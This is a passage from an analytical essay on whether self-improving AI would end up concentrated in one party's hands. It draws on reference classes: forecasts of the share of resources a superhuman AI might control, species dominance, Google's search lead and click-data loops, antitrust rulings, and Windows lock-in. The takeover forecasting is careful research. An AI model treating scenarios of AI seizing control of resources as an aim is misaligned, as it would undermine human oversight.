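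Hundreds of films and investments have known earnings, so a researcher can check whether a set of weights works. No such check exists for self-improving AI. McKinsey Quarterly argues that a reference class exists even for ground-breaking inventions, citing EMI, a music company that launched a new kind of medical scanner in the 1970s and lost the market to firms with better sales networks. The example is fair because companies had sold other machines to hospitals before, and the cause of EMI's failure was already visible in those older cases.

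*The Outside View's Domain* parodies the use of past cases where no such cause is apparent. A character named Plato argues that sleep and waking come from each other, so life must likewise come from death. When his companion objects that the two cases are different, Plato accuses him of ignoring the research on the outside view.

### A range from 5% to 60%

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) measured how much the choice of class matters by making forecasts about artificial general intelligence with many classes and comparing the results. Its forecasts of the share of resources now available to humans that a superhuman AI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%, depending on the class.

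They came from four classes. For each class, Freitas-Groff used several measures to represent control and averaged them in two ways. The figures below are for the first fifty years.

| Class | What represents control | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Share of land or living matter, or decline of wildlife | 6% | 0.014% |
| Major inventions | Chance that an invention transforms the world | 14% | 9% |
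| Governments and companies | Share of spending, jobs, assets or citizens | 20% | 29% |
| AI systems to date | Share of the economy that AI could automate | 31% | 56% |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean here is taken over odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and very small values lower it much more. The arithmetic mean of 50% and 0.01% is about 25%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 and about 0.0001, is the square root of their product, about 0.01, which is a probability of about 1%.

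The low end comes from the class of species. Humans use about half of the world's habitable land, but the other seven species of great ape use almost none. Freitas-Groff therefore included the half itself, the half divided by the eight species of great ape (about 6%), and the half divided by the 450 species of primate (about 0.1%). Another measure was humans and their livestock as a share of all living matter, which is 0.016% before any division. Freitas-Groff then halved the results to allow for an even chance that an AI would act no faster than a biological species and so achieve next to nothing in fifty years. Someone who used the same class but thought that humans were the only relevant species, that land was the right measure and that AI would act faster than a biological species would get 50%.

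Estimates based on past inventions depend just as much on which inventions are counted. The chance that an invention changed the world is about 18% if the class includes only those that might have looked world-changing beforehand, and about 1% if it includes every invention on a long historical list.

The high end comes from extending estimates of how much work AI could automate, which is different from how much AI would control. A warehouse can run entirely on software that does what its owner wants, so automating 56% of an economy doesn't put 56% of it under an AI's control. A figure for the share held by AI, even a perfectly reliable one, also wouldn't show whether one system held it or ten thousand did. Governments and companies together control a very large share of the world's assets, for example, but that share is divided among millions of them.

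Some of the arithmetic is doubtful too. Freitas-Groff gives an overall mean of about 16% to 26%. The lower figure is the weighted arithmetic average of the classes. The higher one is labelled geometric, but combining the four geometric means by their odds with equal weights gives about 5%. Freitas-Groff says the species class received extra weight, which should lower the result further. The 31% mean for AI systems also can't be right if the minimum for that class is 34%, as listed. Freitas-Groff calls the document rough and asks readers not to treat it as definitive.

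Still, the exercise helps answer the complaint about reference class tennis. Freitas-Groff points out that laying out the classes side by side shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Two people who say 6% and 56% can then discuss whether seven other species of ape should count, instead of accusing each other of bias.

### Apes, growth eras and electric motors

People who forecast who will hold AI mostly rely on a few classes of past cases. Some start from human evolution. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, argued that humans dominate other animals because of certain abilities of our brains, and that if machines surpass us in general intelligence, our fate could depend on them as the fate of gorillas now depends on us. Applied to the distribution of AI, this analogy implies that a modest lead in the right ability can be decisive.

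The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. So to have control, the leader in intelligence must also pass some threshold, perhaps language or the ability to build on earlier inventions. We can't learn from the history of apes whether AI has another such threshold ahead of it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution selected for survival and offspring, not technology, so a large gain in the ability to invent could remain unused for a long time until one lineage happened on it. AI firms constantly look for useful abilities, so they would probably find such a gain in smaller steps and sell each one. This is persuasive if the firms can see those steps, but deliberate search could still produce a jump if the useful ability appears only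 when several parts are in place.

The comparison also fails on copying, the third of the five questions. A company can learn a rival's methods by reading about them or hiring the rival's staff, but chimpanzees had no similar way to acquire human genes. Because there was almost no spillover between species, evolution is a good precedent only for a leader that keeps its methods almost perfectly secret.

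Extinctions of large animals suggest that the speed of change also matters. Freitas-Groff notes that 62% to 80% of large animals died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. A common explanation is that animals in Africa and Eurasia had evolved alongside humans and learned to avoid them. Rivals and governments might similarly cope much better with an AI that improves over ten years than with one that improves over ten weeks. But climate also affected the extinctions, and historians of the period still argue about how much.

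Hanson's eras of hunting, farming and industry lead to a different forecast. In 2008 he argued that the first group to enter each era gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than the first group in the previous era, because innovations had become easier to share. Humans displaced their nearest relatives, and farmers displaced or absorbed most hunters, but took thousands of years to do so. Britain industrialised first, but by 1913 the United States and Germany both manufactured more. If the pattern continues, no single party will dominate the next era.

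Three cases are very few for a pattern, and they may not be separate. David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitted one continuously accelerating curve to estimates of world output over the last 12,000 years. If growth followed a single curve, Hanson has no separate eras to extrapolate from. But Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), questioned how much the early data can support, since population estimates for most of that time are close to guesses.

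While Britain led in industry, it acquired an empire that covered almost a quarter of the world's land. Other countries caught up in steel and chemicals, but this did not help the countries Britain had already conquered. A temporary lead can therefore have lasting effects on who holds power if the leader uses it against people who are far behind.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, chose a more familiar class in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, because people controlled them and their effects took decades. An invention must become useful products, people must adopt them, and then organisations must change to benefit. Factories, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once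 owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

If AI follows that course, being first to a better model gives little power by itself, and rivals have years to copy it while hospitals and banks are still learning to use the previous one. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputed that adoption is slow, arguing that people had begun using chatbots for serious work within a few years, often before their employers had any policy on it.

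Fast adoption alone wouldn't undermine the forecast that many parties will hold AI, since a technology can spread quickly to everyone. A bigger problem for the analogy with electricity is that AI could help design better AI, whereas electricity never designed a better power station. A laboratory that uses its own AI for research doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt it, so electricity's slow adoption may not be a guide to the part of AI that matters most for a takeoff. It is still a guide to how quickly a research lead can be turned into wealth or weapons, which involves factories, customers and other things that change slowly.

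### Combining several classes

Each of these classes omits something, so a forecaster might use them all. In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, advised people to build models from several reference classes, combine them, and adjust the result for what they know about the particular case. He also wanted them to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that someone had chosen it.

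One standard way to combine statistical models gives each a probability of being the single correct one, and as data accumulate it tends to put nearly all the weight on one model. Kristine Monteith and colleagues (2011) got better predictions by giving weight to mixtures of models instead. Looking for the one true class for self-improving AI would be a mistake if it is partly like software, because staff carry ideas between firms, and partly like a weapon, because governments may seize it.

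Experiments on analogies give this advice only mixed support. Lovallo and his colleagues found that forecasts based on a class of cases were more accurate than those based on a few familiar ones. But when Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling all 210 of their experts' analogies, accuracy fell from 46% to about 40%. Knowing several cases seems to have helped experts mainly by improving the best analogy they had. The drop could be luck, since the study covered only eight conflicts, but it is a reason not to add poor analogies for the sake of balance.

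Forecasters who adjust a trend for a known obstacle can still adjust too little, as happened with computer chips. The speed of a single processor rose steadily for decades, and anyone who extended the trend would have expected it to continue. But engineers knew that smaller transistors leak more current, and they warned in their industry's 2001 roadmap that this and related problems could block further progress as early as 2003. The old rate of improvement ended around 2004, so understanding the mechanism gave a better forecast than extending the trend. Yet the engineers kept setting targets for processor speed that turned out far too high, and they cut them sharply only in the 2007 roadmap.

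Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, went further than Muehlhauser and proposed dropping the term. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he observed that people use it for reference classes, extending trends, averaging many opinions, deferring to experts and even distrusting anything that sounds strange. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. Kahneman's story, for example, supports asking how long similar projects took, but not dismissing a takeoff because it sounds like science fiction.

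The remark about Google and Windows offers two famous examples and no count, but it gains credibility from the same confusion because it sounds like a forecast from a reference class. To turn it into one, somebody would have to list software leaders regardless of what later happened to them, then count how many lost their lead and find out how long that took.

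## Web search engines

The count starts with search engines because Google is the example used in both threads. A search engine copies web pages, indexes their words, and ranks the pages that match a user's query. At least five search engines were running before Google.

| Search engine | Opened | Builder | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpStation | December 1993 | Jonathon Fletcher, University of Stirling | A program collected the pages, and users could search their titles and headings |
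| WebCrawler | April 1994 | Brian Pinkerton, University of Washington | Users could search every word on a page |
| Lycos | July 1994 | Michael Mauldin, Carnegie Mellon University | A much larger index, with results in order of relevance |
| AltaVista | December 1995 | Digital Equipment Corporation | Fast searches of a still larger index |
| HotBot | May 1996 | *Wired* magazine and the firm Inktomi | An index spread over many cheap computers |
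| Google | September 1998 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Stanford University | Ranking by the links between pages |

Nobody has good market-share figures for the 1990s, because firms that measured web audiences counted how many people visited each site in a month, and one person could visit several. Yahoo led in the 1990s and Google from 2003, according to *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025). Amit Mehta, the judge in the US government's antitrust case against Google, found that Google handled 80% of American searches by 2009 and nearly 90% by 2020. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had about 6%.

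Yahoo began as a directory whose staff sorted websites into categories by hand, which became impractical as the web grew. AltaVista and the other automatic engines could handle the number of pages, but they ranked pages mainly by the words on them, so a page's owner could raise its ranking by repeating a popular word a few hundred times.

Google's ranking method, PageRank, gave each page a score that depended on which other pages linked to it. In simplified form, the calculation divides a page's score equally among the pages it links to. If a newspaper's page has a score of 12 and links to four others, each gets 3 points. A hobbyist's page with a score of 1 and a single link passes on 1 point. The computer repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. Cheating is harder under this method because the owner of a page has to get links from pages that already have high scores.

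*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) argues that Google first won the search market with a clean page and better results than AltaVista, HotBot or Lycos, but later competed unfairly.

PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by their links, was not a secret. Google's founders described it in a 1998 paper, and two years earlier Robin Li, who later co-founded the Chinese search company Baidu, had built an engine that also ranked pages by links. Yahoo hired Google to supply its search results from 2000 to 2004, which introduced Yahoo's users to Google as it was replacing Yahoo.

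Yudkowsky claims that there is a threshold after which nobody can catch the leader, and Google may have crossed one in web search. In 2001 it started using records of which results people clicked to improve its ranking, so its product got better with use. Klein and colleagues credit this change with putting Google in front by 2003, and no rival has overtaken it in more than twenty years. Yahoo had the larger audience in 2000, but that did little to protect it because having more users didn't improve its hand-sorted directory.

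So the remark that Google was not the first search engine is about a market in which the leader's product learned little from its own use. The two decades since then are more like the case of self-improving AI, and Google has kept its lead throughout them. That would strongly support the critic in the 2010 thread if learning from clicks were the reason, but Google also became rich in those years and began paying other firms to make it the default engine on their browsers and phones. Ranking pages by clicks also did not guarantee a lead. Direct Hit did it from 1998 and supplied results to HotBot, and neither ever led the market.

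### How often pioneers win

One market can't show whether pioneers usually lose, and the remark about Google and Windows doesn't include a count of how often they do. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) provides such a count, though for consumer products instead of software. It traces about 500 brands in 50 categories, from sewing machines and soap to personal computers.

Earlier research had found that pioneers do very well. Many of these studies used PIMS, a large database of businesses, in which pioneers held an average of 29% of their markets and 70% of market leaders were pioneers. Golder and Tellis found two serious faults in this research. One was that PIMS contained only businesses that still existed. If ten firms each pioneer a product, five fail and the other five each hold 20% of their markets, a survey of the survivors will show an average share of 20%, although the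 average for all ten is 10%.

The other fault was that someone in each business decided whether it had been "one of the pioneers", and 52% of businesses claimed to have been. Successful firms tend to remember themselves as first. For example, 3M was selling an office copier nine years before Xerox, which many people think was the pioneer.

Golder and Tellis therefore defined a pioneer strictly as the first firm to sell in a new product category, and looked for it in about 450 articles and 125 books, preferring those written when the product was new. Old magazines can name firms that a modern reader would not expect. A 1965 article described the restaurant chain Howard Johnson's as the most fabulous success story in its business, a description that a modern reader would guess was of McDonald's.

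They compared the pioneers with "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when sales of the product began to grow quickly. The table gives their results for 36 of the categories. They left out the other 14, such as beer and flour, because those products are too old for anyone to identify the first seller.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling the product under the original brand | 47% | 8% |
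| Average market share in 1990 | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market in 1990 | 11% | 53% |

The pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19%, so about half of the gap between this study and the earlier ones arises because the earlier ones left out pioneers that failed. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years. Pioneers of durable goods such as dishwashers failed 67% of the time, compared with 28% for pioneers of products such as detergent. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods.

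The categories were not chosen at random, but the selection probably made pioneers look more successful than they are. Twelve of the 36 categories came from a list of brands with long-lasting leads, and another seven had famous pioneers. Even among those seven, only two of the actual pioneers were still leading.

This is good evidence that the first seller usually doesn't keep the market. It is weaker evidence that entering late is a good strategy, because the second column of the table contains only firms that succeeded. They entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, but many other firms must have entered just as late and failed, and a fair test of late entry would have to count those too.

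The second column is more relevant to the distribution of AI. In more than half of the categories, the company that led when the market took off was still leading, often decades later. People who cite the fate of pioneers as a reason to expect many holders of advanced AI overlook this. These leads can also end. Of the companies that led in 1990, IBM sold its personal computer business in 2005, and Kodak, which led in cameras, filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

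It is unclear where Google belongs in this table. Google opened about five years after JumpStation, the average delay for early leaders in the post-war categories. But if the market took off in the mid-1990s, when millions of people first went online, Yahoo was the early leader, and it lost. JumpStation also sold nothing, so it may not count as the pioneer.

None of the 50 categories is software or a website, so the 11% is at best a starting point for an AI firm. A later paper, *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, modelled when a pioneer should do better or worse. Where customers' tastes differ, the pioneer can take the most attractive position first, but later entrants may be able to start with newer technology, as Google clearly did. Neither effect involves a product that improves through use. Search engines can improve this way, so this section examines them more closely than categories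 such as detergent.

### How a search engine learns from clicks

Someone searches for "jaguar top speed" and gets ten links. If most people skip the first link, which is about the car, and click the third, which is about the animal, the engine has learned something that no program could have found in the text of the pages. The loop has four steps:

1. People search, and the engine records what they typed and which results they clicked.
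2. The ranking program moves up the pages that earlier users chose, for that query and for similar ones.
3. The next users find what they want more quickly.
4. Some of them come back more often or tell others, so the engine has more users, who produce more clicks.

Economists have argued that such a loop can leave one firm with the whole market. In a theory by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller, which Klein and colleagues build on, clicks make it cheaper to improve the product. A small firm with a clever idea has to spend heavily to make it work with little data, and the large firm can then copy the idea at lower cost and retake the lead. Investors foresee this and don't fund the small firm. Without challengers, the large firm can put less effort into improving its product.

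Whether the loop produces runaway growth depends on how much each extra click improves the results. A hypothetical engine has 100,000 users in its first month and can learn only from the latest month's clicks. Results based on those clicks attract 200,000 users the next month. From there, each doubling of the monthly click data adds 100,000 users to the following month's total, and each halving subtracts 100,000.

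The second month's clicks are twice the first month's, so 300,000 people use the engine in the third month. They generate three times the original data, or about 1.6 doublings, which brings about 358,000 users in the fourth month. The engine has 384,000, 394,000 and 398,000 users in the next three months. Growth stops at 400,000 because that many users generate four times the original data, which is two doublings, and two doublings attract 400,000 users.

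The result is very different if extra clicks never become less useful. If every additional 100,000 users produced clicks that attracted another 120,000, the monthly gains would be 100,000, 120,000, 144,000 and so on until no new users were left. In terms of Yudkowsky's uranium pile, this engine has a multiplication factor of 1.2, while the first engine's factor drops below 1 as the engine grows.

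If an identical copy of the first engine opens with only 30,000 users, the same rule leaves it with about 26,000 the next month, 7,000 the month after, and then none. With fewer than about 31,000 users, the results are too poor to keep the people whose clicks would improve them. Diminishing returns can therefore stop a leader's growth and still leave a small follower unable to grow.

### How soon extra clicks stop helping

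Klein and colleagues tested this on a real small competitor, the Munich search engine Cliqz. In April 2020, Cliqz ran an experiment for them in which it kept its ranking program the same and changed only how many of its past click records the program could use. The researchers then asked assessors to rate the results from 1 to 7 without telling them which engine or how much data had produced the results.

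For the most popular 5% of queries, the results stopped improving once the program had about 20% of Cliqz's records. On these queries the assessors liked Cliqz's results about as much as Google's. For the other 95%, the results were worse and were still improving when the program used every record that Cliqz had.

Cliqz's users searched for each of those rarer queries only about once a week, but together they made up 74% of all searches. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones, while Cliqz's were much worse. The experiment held Cliqz's program fixed, so missing data must explain at least part of the gap, though Google may also have had a better program for rare queries. It is unknown whether Cliqz could have matched Google with enough data. Cliqz announced its closure shortly after the experiment.

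Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, asked the same question about Bing, a much larger engine. They followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing for a year each to see how results improved as searches accumulated. They measured improvement by the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result. But people who search for a news story on its first day may click more than people who search a week later, even if Bing shows them the same results. The researchers therefore counted only the improvement that came from Bing changing the top result.

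They found a nearly logarithmic relationship between the amount of data and how often users click the top result, so each doubling of the data adds about the same amount. If Bing had all of Google's data, users would click its top result in 24.8% of searches instead of 23.5%. Bing handled about a ninth of the two engines' combined desktop searches, and going from a ninth to all of them takes a little over three doublings, so each doubling adds about 0.4 percentage points.

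The two studies seem to disagree because they looked at different parts of the same curve. Under a logarithmic rule, an engine with a thousandth of the leader's data is ten doublings behind, while Bing is only about three behind. A shortage of data therefore handicapped Cliqz seriously but handicaps Bing only slightly. Likewise, for the invented engines above, the difference between 30,000 and 100,000 users matters far more than the difference between 300,000 and 400,000.

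The last step of the loop, in which better results bring more users, also looks weak. Allcott and colleagues paid some people to use Bing and secretly reversed the order of its results for part of the group, so that the most relevant link came last. These people rated Bing lower, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. A difference that small could be due to chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points.

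When the researchers put both estimates into a model of the American desktop market, the loop added only about 1% to the effect of any other change. If Bing gained 100 users for some other reason, their clicks would attract about one more. In the model, giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's share unchanged at 88.9%. Allcott and colleagues call this analysis speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and covers only new queries.

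The experiment may also understate the loop's effect, because it lasted only a few months, while AltaVista's users took several years to leave for better results. People may put up with one bad list of links and still gradually leave an engine that is consistently worse for five years. But if the estimates are even roughly right, learning from clicks does not explain why Google has stayed ahead of Bing.

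### Defaults and habit

For an experiment, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 people who searched on desktop computers and recorded which engine they used. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches.

The researchers asked one group to choose a default engine and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Bing. Google would predict this, since it has always said that competition is "only a click away" and that people stay because they like the product.

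The researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users accepted. After the two weeks, the researchers asked them to choose again, with no payment either way, and 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Most of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected.

A third group was offered $10 to change their default to Bing for two days. Two months later, those who had accepted still made 46% of their searches on Bing. Of the people still using it, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or been too lazy to.

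Being the default therefore helps Google in two ways. Some people never get round to changing it, and many others never find out that they might prefer another search engine. By the model's estimate, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both engines were. Google would still have about three quarters of the market, because most people prefer it. If every browser came with Bing as the default, Google's share would fall to about 50%, but many people would be using an engine they liked less.

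Defaults also create a second loop, through money. More searches bring in more advertising revenue, which pays for more default positions, which bring more searches. Diminishing returns are less of a limit here than with click data, because one extra dollar can win an auction for the default position on a phone, while the millionth click on a popular query may not improve an engine's results.

### United States v. Google

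The US government sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that it had broken antitrust law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* on the terms of the later judgment restates the finding that Google had "maintained monopolies" in search and in search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. The case concerned how Google kept its lead rather than how it first gained it. PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* puts the value of the agreements at more than $26 billion a year.

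Mehta sided with the government on scale. He found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals together, and nineteen times as many on mobile phones. He concluded that this gave Google an advantage in quality, especially for rare queries. Google had argued that extra data soon stops helping. The Cliqz experiment supports Mehta's finding on rare queries, while the estimates for Bing suggest that Google's argument was mostly right for its largest competitor.

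Mehta's September 2025 remedies decision was milder than the government wanted. Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) notes that Google avoided a forced sale of its Chrome browser. It may also keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others that make it the default, as long as the deals are not exclusive. But a six-year final judgment from December 2025 requires it to give rivals some of its search data and supply them with search results.

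Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes Google's claim that Apple and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience. State governments want to stop the money loop by banning payments for defaults. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) quotes their argument to the appeals court that, without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

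The appeals court had not ruled by the end of October 2026. Both sides had asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Data sharing was behind schedule, and Mehta complained about the delay on 30 October (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

Once the sharing starts, it will be a useful test of how much the clicks matter. Allcott and colleagues predict that it will hardly change Google's share. Klein and colleagues expect it to help small engines with rare queries, and say it is necessary for real competition but probably not sufficient. If small engines improve and still gain no users, defaults and habit will be the more likely cause of Google's long lead.

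### The five questions

Google entered late and still ended up with most of the market. We can use the five questions to judge how much we can learn about self-improving AI from each fact.

Engineers and data on users' clicks both improve a search engine. A rival can hire the engineers but doesn't get the click data by doing so, which makes search closer to self-improving AI than an ordinary product is. The resemblance is limited because clicks only show which existing pages people wanted. They could never have produced PageRank, which two graduate students developed, whereas an AI that does research could produce new methods as well as data.

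Under the logarithmic rule, each improvement of the same size needs twice as much data as the one before. A head start matters less over time when progress slows in this way, as with the leader and follower whose improvements each took twice as long as the last. Search is a reassuring precedent if AI research works the same way, but not much of a precedent if each discovery makes the next one easier.

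Google dominates web search by share of searches, but at least two firms are near the top in quality. Cliqz matched Google on popular queries, and assessors rated Bing only moderately behind Google overall. Followers can also borrow from the leader. One smaller Chinese search engine used the market leader's autocomplete service to help generate its own suggestions. In an experiment that cut off this access for some users, those users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. For advanced AI, the question is who has systems near the best available, so Bing's quality is more relevant than Google's 90% share of searches.

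Users stay with the leading search engine because of defaults, habit and unfamiliarity with the alternatives. These ties are strong even though search has little of the direct network effect that tied people to an operating system, since nobody needs to use the same search engine as their colleagues. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and added a version of ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, but Klein and colleagues found that worldwide search market shares had barely moved by September 2024. A laboratory that uses its best AI for its own research would gain only revenue from such ties.

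Leadership in search gave Google a great deal of money and some influence over which businesses people find, but no power over its rivals or the state. A federal judge ordered it to give data to its competitors, and Google responded by appealing. Bing's survival is therefore no evidence of how rivals would fare against a leader that no court could restrain.

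## Desktop operating systems

Windows, the other product in the 2010 remark, also entered its market late and ended up with most of it. An operating system manages a computer's memory, screen and printer and runs its other programs. A program written for one system usually won't run on another until somebody adapts it, so the choice of operating system limits which programs people can use.

| System | Released | Maker | What became of it |
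|---|---|---|---|
| CP/M | Mid-1970s | Gary Kildall's firm, Digital Research | Common on small business computers until the early 1980s |
| MS-DOS | August 1981 | Microsoft | Came with most PCs until Windows replaced it |
| Macintosh | January 1984 | Apple | Still in second place |
| Windows | November 1985 | Microsoft | Has led since the early 1990s |
| OS/2 | December 1987 | IBM and Microsoft | IBM stopped selling it in 2005 |
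| Linux | 1991 | Linus Torvalds and volunteers | Runs most web servers but few desktops |

In 1980 IBM was preparing its first personal computer and needed an operating system quickly. It could not agree on terms with Digital Research, which made the CP/M operating system, so it turned to Microsoft, then a small firm that sold programming languages. Microsoft had no suitable system and bought one from Seattle Computer Products for less than $100,000. The system's programmer had imitated CP/M closely enough that other firms could convert their CP/M programs without much work.

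IBM's contract allowed Microsoft to sell MS-DOS to other manufacturers. Compaq and others soon built cheaper computers that ran the same programs as the IBM PC, and nearly all of them came with MS-DOS. IBM gradually lost control of the PC market, while Microsoft earned money from both IBM and the firms that copied its PC.

The Macintosh had windows, icons and a mouse almost two years before the first version of Windows, which was slow and couldn't overlap its windows. Windows didn't sell well until its third version, in 1990. But it ran on cheap computers from many manufacturers, and it ran the MS-DOS programs that people already owned. Apple's system came only on Apple's computers, which made up roughly a tenth of worldwide sales in the early 1990s and about 3% by the end of the decade.

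Windows ran on 95.4% of desktop computers in 2009, according to Windows Report's *Operating System Market Share*, and on nine in ten in June 2015, according to Fortune (2015). Linux Stans' *Linux Hits 7.53% Desktop Share* puts Windows at 71.2%, Apple at just under 20% and Linux at 7.5% in July 2026.

The 2026 figures are rough. They come from StatCounter, a firm that measures visits to about a million websites. StatCounter counts page views rather than people, so AI programs that browse the web from Linux computers can raise Linux's share without anybody changing systems, according to Windows Latest's *Linux didn't just eat 10% of Windows market share* (2026). StatCounter's figure for Windows in June 2026 was only 56.6%, but it could not identify the system behind another 21.5% of page views, according to Linux Stans' *Windows Under 60% as Linux Hits a Yearly High*. Hundreds of millions of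 people are very unlikely to have given up Windows in June and come back in July. Other systems were still far behind Windows in October 2026, according to PurePC's *Windows 11 wciąż liderem* (2026).

### Arthur's model of two competing products

Windows held its market for over thirty years, even though it was neither first nor clearly the best. The usual explanation is a network effect. Other firms prefer to write programs for the system with the most users, because they can sell more copies, and users prefer the system with the most programs.

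The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this kind of loop in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two products. Two kinds of buyer prefer different products, but each sale of a product makes it more attractive to later buyers of both kinds.

For example, suppose office workers would get 10 points of value from system A and 7.5 from system B if nobody else used either, and designers would get 7.5 from A and 10 from B. Each existing user of a system adds 1 point to its value for the next buyer. Six people arrive in this order:

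| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Users of A | Users of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 | 0 |
| Designer | 8.5 | 10 | B | 1 | 1 |
| Office worker | 11 | 8.5 | A | 2 | 1 |
| Office worker | 12 | 8.5 | A | 3 | 1 |
| Office worker | 13 | 8.5 | A | 4 | 1 |
| Designer | 11.5 | 11 | A | 5 | 1 |

The last designer would prefer B if the two systems had equally many users, but buys A because of its lead. Every later buyer will also choose A, which widens the lead. Economists call this lock-in. It happens once A's lead is greater than the designers' natural preference for B divided by the value of each extra user. Here that is 2.5 / 1, so a lead of three users is enough.

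If two more designers arrive, they also buy A, which then has seven users to B's one. But if the same eight people arrive in reverse order, the first three are designers, who give B a three-user lead, and the other five also buy B. The buyers and products are the same in both cases, so someone who knew everything about them except the order of arrival could not have predicted the winner.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note, treats A's lead as a random walk that stops when it reaches a barrier on either side. If each new buyer is equally likely to be an office worker or a designer, A and B each have a 50% chance of locking in, and lock-in takes nine purchases on average in this example. A's chance rises to two in three if it starts with one user, and to five in six if it starts with two. This fits the 2010 defender's view that being first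 is a large but not necessarily decisive advantage, but it fits less well with the defender's hope that no party would pull away, because in this model one of the two always does.

That result depends on extra users continuing to add value. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur noted that two products can share a market if further adoption eventually stops adding value. Suppose this happens once a system has two users. Then A can never be worth more than 9.5 points to a designer, who gets at least 10 from B, so designers always buy B. This may be part of why the Macintosh survived. Once it had good programs for design and publishing, the thousands of other programs for Windows mattered little to people who did that work.

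### How often the worse product wins

Arthur thought lock-in could leave people with an inferior product. His examples included the QWERTY keyboard and the petrol car, which he suspected had beaten steam cars because of a small early lead. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They accepted that early choices affect later ones, and that people sometimes regret choices that looked sensible at the time. But they argued that a market has failed only if somebody knew, or could have found out, that another choice was better and people still didn't make it.

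In one of Arthur's examples, the first buyer gets 10 points from product A and 4 from product B, but B improves faster and is better once it has more than thirty users. Buyers who look only at what they would get today all choose A. If they know how both products will improve and expect many others to buy, they can choose B from the start. If nobody knows, nobody could have avoided the mistake. Lock-in is therefore harmful only if someone knows B is better, ordinary buyers don't, and the person who knows can't profit from the knowledge.

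B's owner can profit by paying people to use it early. Suppose each user makes B 0.3 points more valuable to the next, while A has no users and stays at 10. B's owner has to pay the first buyer 6 points to make up the difference, the second 5.7, and so on until the 21st buyer needs no payment, for a total of 63 points. If the owner then charges each later buyer the full difference between B and A, it recovers the money by the 41st buyer. A's owner could offer payments too, but the owner of a product that will eventually be worth more can afford larger ones.

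Liebowitz and Margolis also examined the contest between two home video recorder formats, Betamax and VHS, in which a pioneer with a two-year lead and a network effect lost to a product that people preferred. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself until VHS machines arrived in 1977. Because the VHS cassette was larger, the machines could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax, and within months they were outselling it. People often cite this as a victory for the worse product, but picture quality was about the same, and buyers evidently cared more about recording a whole football game than about having a small cassette.

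This is good evidence against the idea that any small lead is permanent, though it comes from an early stage, when few households owned a recorder. The argument about subsidies is weaker for operating systems. IBM was far richer than Microsoft when OS/2 came out, and it still couldn't attract enough developers. Perhaps OS/2 was not enough of an improvement to be worth switching to, as Liebowitz and Margolis would probably say. But whether the winner deserved to win matters little for predicting who will hold a technology. If one firm has 95% of a market for decades, the market is concentrated even if that firm makes the best product.

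### United States v. Microsoft

The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. The trial judge found in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (Jackson, 1999) that a new operating system could not draw many customers away from Windows even if Microsoft charged far more than a competitive price for a long time. In 2000 he ordered Microsoft to split into two companies.

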